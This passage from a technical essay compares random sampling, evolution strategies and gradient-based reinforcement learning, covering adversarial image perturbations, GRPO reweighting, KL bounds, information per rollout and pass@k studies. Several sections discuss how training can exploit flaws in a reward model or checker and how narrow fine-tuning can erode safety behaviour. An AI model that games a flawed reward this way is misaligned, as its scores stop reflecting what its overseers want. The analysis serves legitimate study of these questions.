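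Large components are extremely rare. The points of the sphere at height $c$ form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which makes the density of $c$ proportional to $(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. Integrating this from $a$ to 1 gives, for large $d$,

$$P(c\ge a)\approx\frac{(1-a^2)^{(d-1)/2}}{a\sqrt{2\pi d}}.$$

Half the gain of the gradient step corresponds to $a=\tfrac12$. At $d=1{,}000$ the numerator is about $10^{-62.4}$ and the denominator about 40, so the probability is about $10^{-64}$.

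| Dimensions | Typical component along the gradient | Chance of at least half the gradient step's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 in 20 million |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | $10^{-64}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | less than $10^{-62{,}000}$ |

Matching half a gradient step in 1,000 dimensions would take about $10^{64}$ random draws. The best of a billion random steps would have a component of only about 0.19 along the gradient.

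This makes derivatives look more powerful than they are, because much of the gap comes from what best-of-n throws away. A step that lowers the score is as informative as one that raises it, since the opposite step would have helped. Stich, Müller and Gärtner (2011), in *Optimization of Convex Functions with Random Pursuit*, prove that if one multiplies each random unit direction by its component along a fixed vector, the average of the results is that vector divided by $d$. So if we weight every random step by the change in score it produced and add them all up, the sum points roughly along the gradient. With $n$ random steps and a score that is exactly linear, the sum has a component along the gradient of about

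$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d/n}}$$

of its length. In 1,000 dimensions, about 330 random steps are enough to reach one half. Picking the best of them would take $10^{64}$.

Evolution strategies, a family of optimizers that try random changes to a model's weights, combine scores in this way and then take a step. Stich and colleagues analyse a search that repeatedly picks a random direction and moves to the best point along it. If the slope along a direction is $s$ and the curvature is $\kappa$, the best gain is $s^2/(2\kappa)$. For random directions, $s^2$ averages $|g|^2/d$, so each step gains about $1/d$ as much as a gradient step. On smooth convex functions, which have no misleading local optima, the search needs at most on the order of $d$ times as many steps as gradient descent. Independent sampling needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with $d$. Most of the advantage over independent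 sampling therefore comes from taking steps and using every score. Derivatives save a further factor of about $d$, which is in the billions for a model with billions of weights.

### Small changes to images

Image classifiers are an early and well-measured example of this gap. By the mid-2010s, researchers knew that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image's pixels could make a network mislabel it, although the same networks were robust to random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how large the difference should be. Suppose the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to an image with $d$ pixel values. The shortest way across is perpendicular to the boundary, and the gradient gives that direction. A random direction has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along the perpendicular, so noise has to be about $\sqrt d$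 times larger to cross.

For a network that classifies photographs, $\sqrt d$ is about 400. In one example, the random noise needed to make the network label a cauliflower as an artichoke is plainly visible, while the chosen perturbation is smaller by a factor on the order of $\sqrt d$.

Fawzi and colleagues tested a more general version of the formula. If a search can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the factor should be $\sqrt{d/m}$. They measured it on four networks, using 1,000 images for each estimate and subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. The averages were within 10% of the prediction. Restricting the search to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore makes the smallest successful perturbation only about ten times longer. The measurements don't extend to a single random direction, so the factor of 400 relies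 more on the theory.

Later work broadly confirmed these results. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise and found the same $\sqrt d$ scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, so this robustness to noise isn't peculiar to neural networks. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the boundary is far away in most random cross-sections of the space around an image, though it can be close and strongly curved in others.

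Gradients pose a problem for the bounded-search objection. Consider perturbations twice as long as the shortest one that works. If the boundary is flat, a random perturbation of this length succeeds only if its component along the perpendicular to the boundary is at least half its length. For an image with about 150,000 pixel values, the probability of this is below $10^{-9{,}000}$. By the objection's arithmetic, no search could find such an image, but a search that uses gradients finds one easily.

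### Where the comparison breaks down

The calculation holds only for steps short enough that the score is close to linear. If the score curves downwards along the gradient with curvature $\kappa$, a step of length $t$ gains $t|g|-\kappa t^2/2$. The gain is largest at $t=|g|/\kappa$ and falls to zero at twice that length. When the score curves much more sharply in a few directions than in the rest, gradient ascent has to keep its steps short enough for those directions and makes slow progress in the others.

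The calculation also compares steps of equal length, which isn't always appropriate. A random step $\sqrt d$ times longer than the gradient step typically has a component of the same size along the gradient, and the extra length does no harm if the score hardly changes in the other directions. Some evidence suggests that this is roughly the case when people adapt a large language model to a new task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combinations of parameters can work as well as adjusting all the parameters. If only ten directions affected the score, a long random step would need to align with the gradient only within those ten, and the 6% in the first row of the table would apply.

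Gradient training can't be treated as a random step. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) considers whether training a model on a narrow, harmless task could damage its safety behaviour. If the update were a random direction and safety depended on a small, fixed set of directions, the probability of significant damage would be exponentially small. Real training runs systematically violate this prediction, because training follows the directions that affect its loss, and these may overlap with the directions that matter for safety.

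A gradient also gives no information about distant solutions. It is zero at a local optimum, so gradient ascent gets stuck there, much as the evolutionary algorithm did at the string of all ones. Adding noise to gradient descent can guarantee that it reaches the global optimum, but Jordana and colleagues note that the guarantee has limited practical value because it holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps. The gradient is also zero almost everywhere when the score is pass or fail, since a tiny change to a program's output rarely turns a failure into a pass.

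### Differentiating the score, or only the policy

"Optimizing a model with gradients" can describe two different situations. In one, the computer differentiates the score itself. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to make prettier pictures and has a neural network that rates beauty. The rating is a smooth function of the pixels, and the pixels are a smooth function of the generator's weights, so backpropagation can run from the rating through the picture into the generator. For each picture, it computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the rating.

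Clark, Vicol and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). They raised an aesthetic classifier's ratings of its images more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement-learning methods had. With too much of this training, the generator collapsed towards one kind of high-scoring image regardless of the prompt. The misclassified cauliflower is a simpler case of the same over-optimization. Its highest score is now for "artichoke", but a person still sees a cauliflower.

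Reinforcement learning on text usually can't do this. A sentence consists of discrete words, and a program that checks an answer has no useful derivative. Each rollout receives only a single number $R$. The policy gradient, the basis of most such training, uses the identity

$$\nabla E[R]=E\big[R\,\nabla\ln p(y)\big],$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the policy produces the output $y$. Backpropagation calculates $\nabla\ln p(y)$, which shows how to change every weight so that this particular output becomes more likely. It contains no information about how to change the output so that it scores higher. That information comes only from comparing the scores of different rollouts. A rollout with a pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit, even if the model has a trillion weights.

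The factor-of-$d$ savings from differentiating a score therefore don't carry over to reinforcement learning with a scalar reward. Like an evolution strategy, a policy gradient method tries variations and moves towards those that score better, without differentiating the score. It varies the outputs, whereas an evolution strategy varies the weights, and it can reinforce only outputs the policy has already produced. Ordinary policy-gradient training wouldn't exploit a flaw in a reward model that no sampled output triggers, but differentiating the reward model could lead the search straight to it.

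### Gradient descent as random sampling

Several researchers have argued that gradient descent is much closer to random sampling than the numbers above suggest. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) measured how likely a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is to end up computing a particular function, meaning a particular set of labels on test images. It compared this with the probability that a network with random weights computes the same function, given that it labels the training data correctly. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, so training tends to find functions that fill a large share of weight space.

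*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, directly compared random sampling with gradient descent. One of its methods repeatedly drew random weights until a network labeled all its training examples correctly. With small training sets, networks found this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

The training sets were small because fitting larger ones by random sampling takes too many draws. If a random network had an even chance of getting each two-way label right, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion draws, and fitting 10,000 would take around $10^{3{,}010}$. Random networks favour simple functions, so realistic data would need fewer draws, but direct sampling still soon becomes impossible as the training set grows. Mingard and colleagues therefore had to estimate the sampling probability with a mathematical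 approximation.

These results concern which solution a search finds at a given score, not how many evaluations it needs. If they hold generally, gradient descent to a score $s$ would find a typical member of the set of solutions that score at least $s$, as independent sampling would if it continued until it found one. Sampling could still need astronomically more draws than gradient descent needs evaluations. The score reached would then be a better warning sign of edge instantiation than the search method. It is uncertain how far the finding extends, because the evidence comes from classifiers that fit labelled data, and neither paper tested whether it holds when a model is pushed far into the tail of a flawed reward.

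### Random guessing around pretrained weights

Gan and Isola present a more direct challenge from large language models. They added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and measured how often the noisy copies did at least as well as the original on a given task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, none of 500 copies of the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) matched or beat the original, but 64% did at 32 billion parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. The copies tended to be specialists that did better on one task and worse on others. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood dense with useful specialists a thicket.

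RandOpt is close to best-of-n in weight space. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and answers each new question by a vote among them. On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 63.6%. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, left it at about 10% with the same amount of computation.

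RandOpt doesn't contradict the calculation for random steps, because its steps are long. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of eight billion weights gives a step of length 89, of which only about 0.001 lies along any particular direction. The method can work only if the model tolerates the rest of that step and few directions matter. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, found evidence that few directions matter. When they split the best-scoring perturbations into random halves, both halves varied along the same few directions more than chance would predict in all 25 combinations of model and task.

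Most of RandOpt's gain, however, comes from the vote. In Zhang and colleagues' results for those 25 combinations, the best noisy copy beat the original model by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and the vote of 50 beat it by 14.4. For Llama on Countdown, the best copy scored 10.7%, no better than the original. The best copy's gain is probably small partly because of luck in the selection, since 200 questions are too few to rank thousands of similar models reliably. A vote can also raise accuracy without finding a better model. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and each wrong answer at most 10% of the time, a large enough vote is almost always right.

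Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, went further and left the weights unchanged. They reproduced the original gains, then obtained similar ones by adding a fixed random bias to the scores a model gives each possible next word, keeping the best biases and voting. With 5,000 candidates each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. For a strong model, ordinary repeated sampling with a vote was sometimes enough. It brought OLMo-3-7B to 92.1% on Countdown, against 91.7% for the noisy weights. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for such a vote, so this baseline seems to depend on how it is run. On weaker models, selection still mattered. Dufour and colleagues argue that the gains don't require useful models near the pretrained weights, though they don't deny that such models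 may exist.

Gan and Isola also ran an evolution strategy that scored nearly the same number of models, 30 at a time for 167 steps. When both methods could use a vote of 50, the evolution strategy scored higher in 26 of 42 combinations of model and task, and RandOpt in 15, with one tie. This advantage was nothing like the exponential gap in the table. RandOpt is faster because all its copies can run at once. A smaller run with 2,000 copies took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors.

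Combining the random copies into a step makes them more useful. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) notes that evolution strategies do this. Zhang and colleagues built a single update from 500 scored perturbations, giving more weight to those that scored well and agreed with one another. If the update passed a test on separate examples, they sampled again around the new model. The resulting model beat the original by 8.1 points on average, five times the gain of RandOpt's best single copy. Llama reached 42.3% on Countdown without any vote.

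A thicket means that these improvements were never very rare. If more than half of all random copies match the original model, a few thousand independent draws are more than enough to find a somewhat better one, and best-of-n gives a roughly correct estimate of how far a search reaches. Some of these improvements are also shallow. When Gan and Isola broke down the gain of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from fixing the format of answers that were already correct, and 12.3 came from solving problems the original had got wrong.

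The method achieves almost nothing on a network without pretraining, where good weights are extremely rare but gradient descent can still find them. Its gains also level off as the number of copies grows. Gan and Isola suggest that going further may require leaving the thicket, where good solutions are common, for regions where they may again be so rare that only a more structured search can find them.

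## How reinforcement learning makes rare outputs common

Policy-gradient training can reinforce only outputs that the policy has already produced, but over many rounds it can turn an output that the base model would produce once in a million attempts into the usual answer. The number of rollouts this takes depends mainly on how long the rare output takes to first appear.

### One round of policy-gradient training

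Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a standard method for training language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes it for tasks with a pass-or-fail score, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. Each round has four steps.

1. The policy generates a group of rollouts for each question in a batch.
2. A checker gives each rollout a score of 1 or 0.
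3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the rollout's advantage.
4. A gradient step changes the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure has one of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With one success among 16 rollouts, the success gets 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so the success's advantage equals the 15 failures' combined advantage in magnitude. With 15 successes, the single failure gets −3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and that question contributes nothing to the policy update.

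GRPO usually limits how far the policy moves in two ways. Clipping removes any benefit from making a successful rollout more than, say, 1.2 times as likely as it was at the start of the round. A KL penalty lowers the objective by $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, often the model before reinforcement learning.

### Exponential reweighting

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate the ideal result of training. Suppose training finds the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average score minus the penalty, $E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the base distribution. The best policy is

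$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective shows why:

$$E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

If one output scores a point more than another, training therefore multiplies its relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$. Now suppose that developers repeat the procedure and use each round's result as the reference for the next. After $M$ rounds,

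$$\pi_M(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{M r(y)/\beta}.$$

The exponents from successive rounds add up, so with a pass-or-fail score, each round multiplies the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by the same factor. At $\beta=1.44$ the factor is 2, and ten rounds multiply the odds by 1,024. If the score is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, each round raises the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the mean advances steadily, as it does in the re-centring search.

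The exponents don't accumulate across rounds if the penalty is always measured against the original model. With a 0-or-1 score, the odds of success end at $e^{1/\beta}$ times the original model's odds, however many rounds are run. At $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, which would raise a one-in-a-million success rate to about 2%.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this anchor considerably. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, Mroueh's formula for the success rate $p_k$ after round $k$ is equivalent to

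$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{k-1}(1-p_{k-1})}}\right).$$

Each round multiplies the same base odds $p_0/(1-p_0)$ by an exponential factor, and the previous round affects only the exponent. Under certain conditions the success rate settles at a fixed point, which is always above the base rate. The square root is at most one half, so the factor is at least $e^{2/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, this minimum is about 485 million, enough to raise a one-in-a-million success rate above 99%.

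Multiplying a probability of exactly zero by any factor leaves it at zero. The formulas also assume that training finds the exact optimum and uses the true success rate. In practice, training estimates the average score from a sample of rollouts, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

### A behaviour with probability one in a million

Suppose a behaviour earns the maximum score but has a base probability of one in a million, and each round scores 512 rollouts. The behaviour first appears after about 2,000 rounds on average, or about a million rollouts. If each later round doubles its odds, its probability reaches about one half after about 20 more rounds, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. Those 20 rounds take only about 10,000 rollouts.

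| Base probability | Average rounds to the first sighting | Doublings needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | 2 million | 30 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 billion | 40 |

If a behaviour starts with probability p, it takes an average of 1/p samples to appear for the first time, while raising its probability until it is common takes about log₂(1/p) doublings. Until the behaviour first appears, reinforcement learning searches for it no faster than independent sampling does, unless something else it learns makes the behaviour more likely.

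The estimate of 20 rounds is optimistic, because the behaviour is still very rare after it first appears. If its odds double only when it appears in a batch, the second appearance takes another 1,000 rounds on average and the third about 500, for a total of about 3,900 rounds for the whole process. If a single appearance raised the odds a hundredfold, the total would stay close to 2,000.

How strongly a success raises its own odds depends on the training method. Let $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of success. The success rate changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so a gradient step that raises the plain average score changes $z$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, this factor is about a millionth. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which raises the factor to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about a thousandth. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) analyses this dependence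 on the success rate and proposes choosing tasks of suitable difficulty to escape sparse rewards.

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, divide by the success rate itself, which leaves a push of $1-p$, or nearly 1 when success is rare. They compared this method with plain policy-gradient training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network guessed each photograph's category and learned only whether the guess was right. An untrained network is right about once in 1,000 guesses, so 1,024 guesses per photograph usually include a correct one. With that many guesses, plain training still made no meaningful progress, while the reweighted method closely matched ordinary supervised training, in which the network is shown the right label.

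Reweighting does nothing before the first success, however. From the result that Tajwar and colleagues prove about their method, it follows that with $N$ rollouts the average push is

$$(1-p)\big(1-(1-p)^N\big).$$

The second factor is pass@$N$, the probability that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has a pass@512 of about 0.0005.

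A long wait is also risky, because the policy may settle on something else. Suppose a mediocre behaviour starts at 10% and also scores above average, and training doubles its odds in each of ten rounds. Its probability rises to about 99%. If everything else shrinks in proportion, the one-in-a-million behaviour falls to about one in 100 million, and the average wait to first see it rises from 2,000 rounds to about 200,000. Exact exponential reweighting would eventually favour the better behaviour, but that behaviour may never appear in the samples used for training. Under independent sampling, it would have kept its one-in-a-million chance on every draw.

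### Partial credit, easier tasks and shared weights

Partial credit can remove most of the wait for a first success. Suppose the behaviour has six independent steps, and the policy gets each right one time in ten. It gets all six right once in a million attempts, and a pass-or-fail score gives no reward until that happens. If each correct step earns a point, every batch of 512 rollouts contains about 50 rewarded examples of each step. For the full behaviour to occur half the time, each step has to reach a probability of about 89%, which takes between six and seven doublings of its odds. At one doubling per round, even learning the steps one at a time would take fewer than 40 rounds, or about 20,000 rollouts instead of a million.

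The same applies to tricks that fool the checker, if it gives higher marks for each partial step towards them.

Easier tasks can help even without partial credit, because a model uses the same weights for every task. A small training step on one output changes the log-probability of another by roughly the product of the step size, the advantage, and the dot product of the two outputs' log-probability gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing one output also makes the other more likely.

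Suppose a behaviour succeeds once in 100 attempts on easy tasks and once in a million on hard ones. A batch of 512 easy rollouts contains about five successes, so training can begin at once. Raising the success rate on easy tasks from 1% to 99% increases the log-odds by 9.2. If half of this increase carries over to the hard tasks, the odds of success on them rise about 100-fold, and the first success takes about 20 batches instead of 2,000.

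Mroueh's experiment suggests that some learning carries over to problems the model hasn't trained on. After a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on the GSM8K maths problems, its average success rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Among a few randomly chosen test problems, those with a measured base rate of zero hardly improved. Mroueh took this as support for the formula, which treats every question separately, but each base rate was measured from only 50 samples, and a problem with a true rate of several percent can produce no successes in 50 attempts.

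Other evidence suggests that what a model learns from one task can carry over to few others. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord recalls that training DeepMind's agents on one Atari game usually hindered their learning of another. Those agents learned from scratch, however, whereas a pretrained language model already uses much of the same knowledge across tasks.

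Developers can also raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post its author labels speculative, gives this as the reason "mid-training" is growing in importance. In mid-training, a model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour developers want, such as examples of agents carrying out tasks. The behaviour then becomes common enough for reinforcement learning to sample, and the policy does not have to move as far. A behaviour that was one in a million for the pretrained model may be one in a hundred after mid-training, so the equivalent number of draws depends on which model is used as the base.

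### How far a KL budget reaches

The identity behind exponential reweighting also limits how much the average score can rise for a given KL divergence. Suppose that the tails of the base score are sub-Gaussian, meaning that they are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. More precisely, if $\mu$ is the base mean, there is a $\sigma$ such that $\ln E_0[e^{t(r-\mu)}]\le t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$. Setting $\beta=1/t$ in the identity gives

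$$E_\pi[r]-\mu\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, which leaves

$$E_\pi[r]-\mu\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a better training algorithm cannot improve on this bound. A larger rise is possible only if the score has fatter tails under the base model.

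At a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model, the average score can rise by at most about 4.5 standard deviations, and at 100 nats by about 14. If the score is normally distributed, exponential reweighting reaches these limits exactly. A sample from the base model would then score as high as the 10-nat limit about once in 260,000 attempts, and as high as the 100-nat limit about once in $10^{45}$.

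The same bound applies to every method, but the number of rollouts required differs. Best-of-n would need about $10^{44}$ draws to reach 100 nats. If each round of reinforcement learning raised the mean score by half a standard deviation without reducing the spread, about 28 rounds would be enough. It is uncertain whether a real policy could do this, because it would have to keep generating outputs whose differences in score indicate how to improve further.

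Gao and colleagues had already found the square-root pattern experimentally in 2022, for the proxy score under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The gold score, which stood in for human judgement, eventually fell as the policy moved further from the base. Beirami and colleagues, like OpenAI, report that best-of-n often gains more per nat than reinforcement learning, citing the Gao study and two later ones.

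A policy can diverge from the base model without raising its score. If it learns to begin every answer with a phrase that had a base probability of one in a million, its divergence rises by 13.8 nats even if the phrase has no effect on the score. Small changes also add up over a long output. An average shift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. That much divergence would allow the score to rise by up to ten standard deviations, but the shifts may only have changed the writing style.

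When the proxy score has a heavy tail, its average can rise a lot even if the KL divergence from the base model is small. Suppose training raises the combined probability of a group of outputs from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, because the other 999 outputs in 1,000 are distributed as before. If the group scored six standard deviations above the mean, the average would rise by just 0.006 standard deviations. If a flaw in the reward model made it score a million standard deviations above the mean, the average would rise by 1,000.

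In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average factor by which the new policy has raised the probability of its own outputs. In the example, one output in 1,000 has become a million times more likely, so the average factor is about 1,000 and the divergence is 6.9 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, limiting the Rényi divergence does limit the rise in the average score. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, a Rényi penalty kept the proxy score closer to the gold score than a KL penalty did.

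### How much a rollout can teach

Independent sampling and sequential search also differ in how much information they can use, measured in bits. Picking the best of $n$ independent draws selects one candidate among $n$, which takes at most $\log_2 n$ bits to specify, so a million draws select at most about 20 bits. A search that receives $n$ pass-or-fail scores one after another can gain up to $n$ bits, because each score can influence every later attempt, just as 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item among a million.

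If the random numbers a search uses are fixed in advance, best-of-n can return at most $n$ different outputs. A sequential search can take a different path after each pass-or-fail result, so it can end at up to $2^n$ different outputs. If the target has a base probability of $q$ and its location is unknown, so that any given output is in it with probability $q$, best-of-n succeeds with probability at most $nq$ and the sequential search with probability at most $2^n q$.

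The second limit is only a ceiling, and most searches come nowhere near it. A pass-or-fail score conveys a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. In general it conveys at most

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the success rate.

| Success rate | Average successes in 512 rollouts | Maximum information in 512 rollouts (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 256 | 512 |
| 10% | 51 | 240 |
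| 1% | 5 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 6 |
| One in a million | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

The first-sighting bottleneck can be measured in bits. At a success rate of one in a million, a million rollouts convey about 21 bits in total, almost the same as the 20 bits that best-of-n selects. Once the success rate reaches 50%, one batch can convey 25 times as much.

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman extends the limit of one bit per rollout to scores with more than two levels. If the advantage can take $B$ values, a policy-gradient update conveys at most $\log_2 B$ bits about the score.

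Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines used this argument to predict that reinforcement learning would need to adjust very few parameters. They tested the prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA correction to Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters, and training it worked as well as training all eight billion weights.

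The result fits the argument but doesn't show how many bits the model learned. Three million parameters could probably store far more than 320,000 bits, and a small correction might also be enough because only a few directions in weight space matter for the task. Thinking Machines adds that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An agent that also learned to predict its observations could learn more from each episode.

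In his article for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. He estimates that each token of text provides up to 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. A reasoning model may generate more than 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million on long agentic tasks, before it receives a pass-or-fail score, which provides at most one bit. Partial credit could raise that limit, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits from it. These bit counts are upper limits, as he notes, and some bits are worth more than others. He guesses that low information per token limits how broadly a model learns from reinforcement learning, rather than how well it learns the tasks it is trained on.

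*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information, but those bits concern exactly the task developers care about, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to that task. As evidence, the post claims that reinforcement learning works better than training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

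This evidence is weak. The model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no new information about the task. The only new information is which rollouts succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses that too. The method Tajwar and colleagues propose is also close to imitating successful rollouts, because it averages the gradients of only the successes, apart from a correction for noise. It outperformed GRPO on every model and task they tested.

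In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord also estimates from the benchmark results of OpenAI's reasoning models that computation for reinforcement learning typically has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in computation when answering questions. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's estimate also compares reinforcement learning with longer reasoning, so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning compares with more independent draws.

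One bit per rollout is very little compared with pretraining, but selecting one of a million independent samples gives far less, only about 0.00002 bits per sample. Making a one-in-a-million output nearly certain on one question takes only about 20 bits. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million rollouts in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Those rollouts could have conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, enough to learn about 270,000 unrelated one-in-a-million answers. To do better on more questions than that, the model would have to learn something that many answers share.

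## Whether trained models go beyond repeated sampling of the base model

After reinforcement learning, a language model often needs only one attempt to answer a question that its base model would get right once in a hundred attempts. Researchers disagree about whether training can also reach solutions that no feasible number of base model samples would contain. The usual test compares the two models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. The base model should catch up as k grows if training only makes existing solutions more frequent, but the trained model should stay ahead if it gains many new solutions and loses few old ones.

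### The pass@k comparison

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on maths problems, where the score depended only on whether the answer was correct.

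With one attempt per problem (k=1), the trained models were ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k=128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero and DAPO, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also fell behind as k increased. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

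With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain much of the base models' lead.

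Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model could already have produced all the trained model's reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the problems that the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. But this test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average per token, so small differences compound over a long answer. Raising the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer from 1.10 to 1.12 makes it about 67 million times less likely.

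They also compared a single answer from a trained model with 256 answers from the base model. They trained the same base model with six reinforcement-learning algorithms on 2,000 problems, with 8 rollouts per problem on each pass. On held-out problems of the same kind, the trained models' pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Thirty-two passes would score 256 rollouts for each training problem, but treating a run of that length as best-of-256 would overestimate the trained model by more than 40 points.

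However, this comparison favors independent sampling. Pass@256 counts a question as solved if any of the 256 answers is right, so achieving that solve rate in practice requires a checker that can pick out the right answer. The trained model gives one answer, without a checker, to questions that were not used for rollouts in training.

### How training loses solutions

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It usually falls during reinforcement learning, because each update moves probability towards outputs that have scored well. This entropy collapse does no harm on a question that the favoured approach can solve, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, however many routes lead to it. But the model loses coverage on questions where the favoured approach fails.

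Suppose 80% of problems need algebra, 20% need geometry, and the right approach succeeds one time in five. The base model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem, and it tries algebra 90% of the time. Algebra succeeds more often overall, so training raises its share of attempts, say to 99.9%.

| | Base model | After training |
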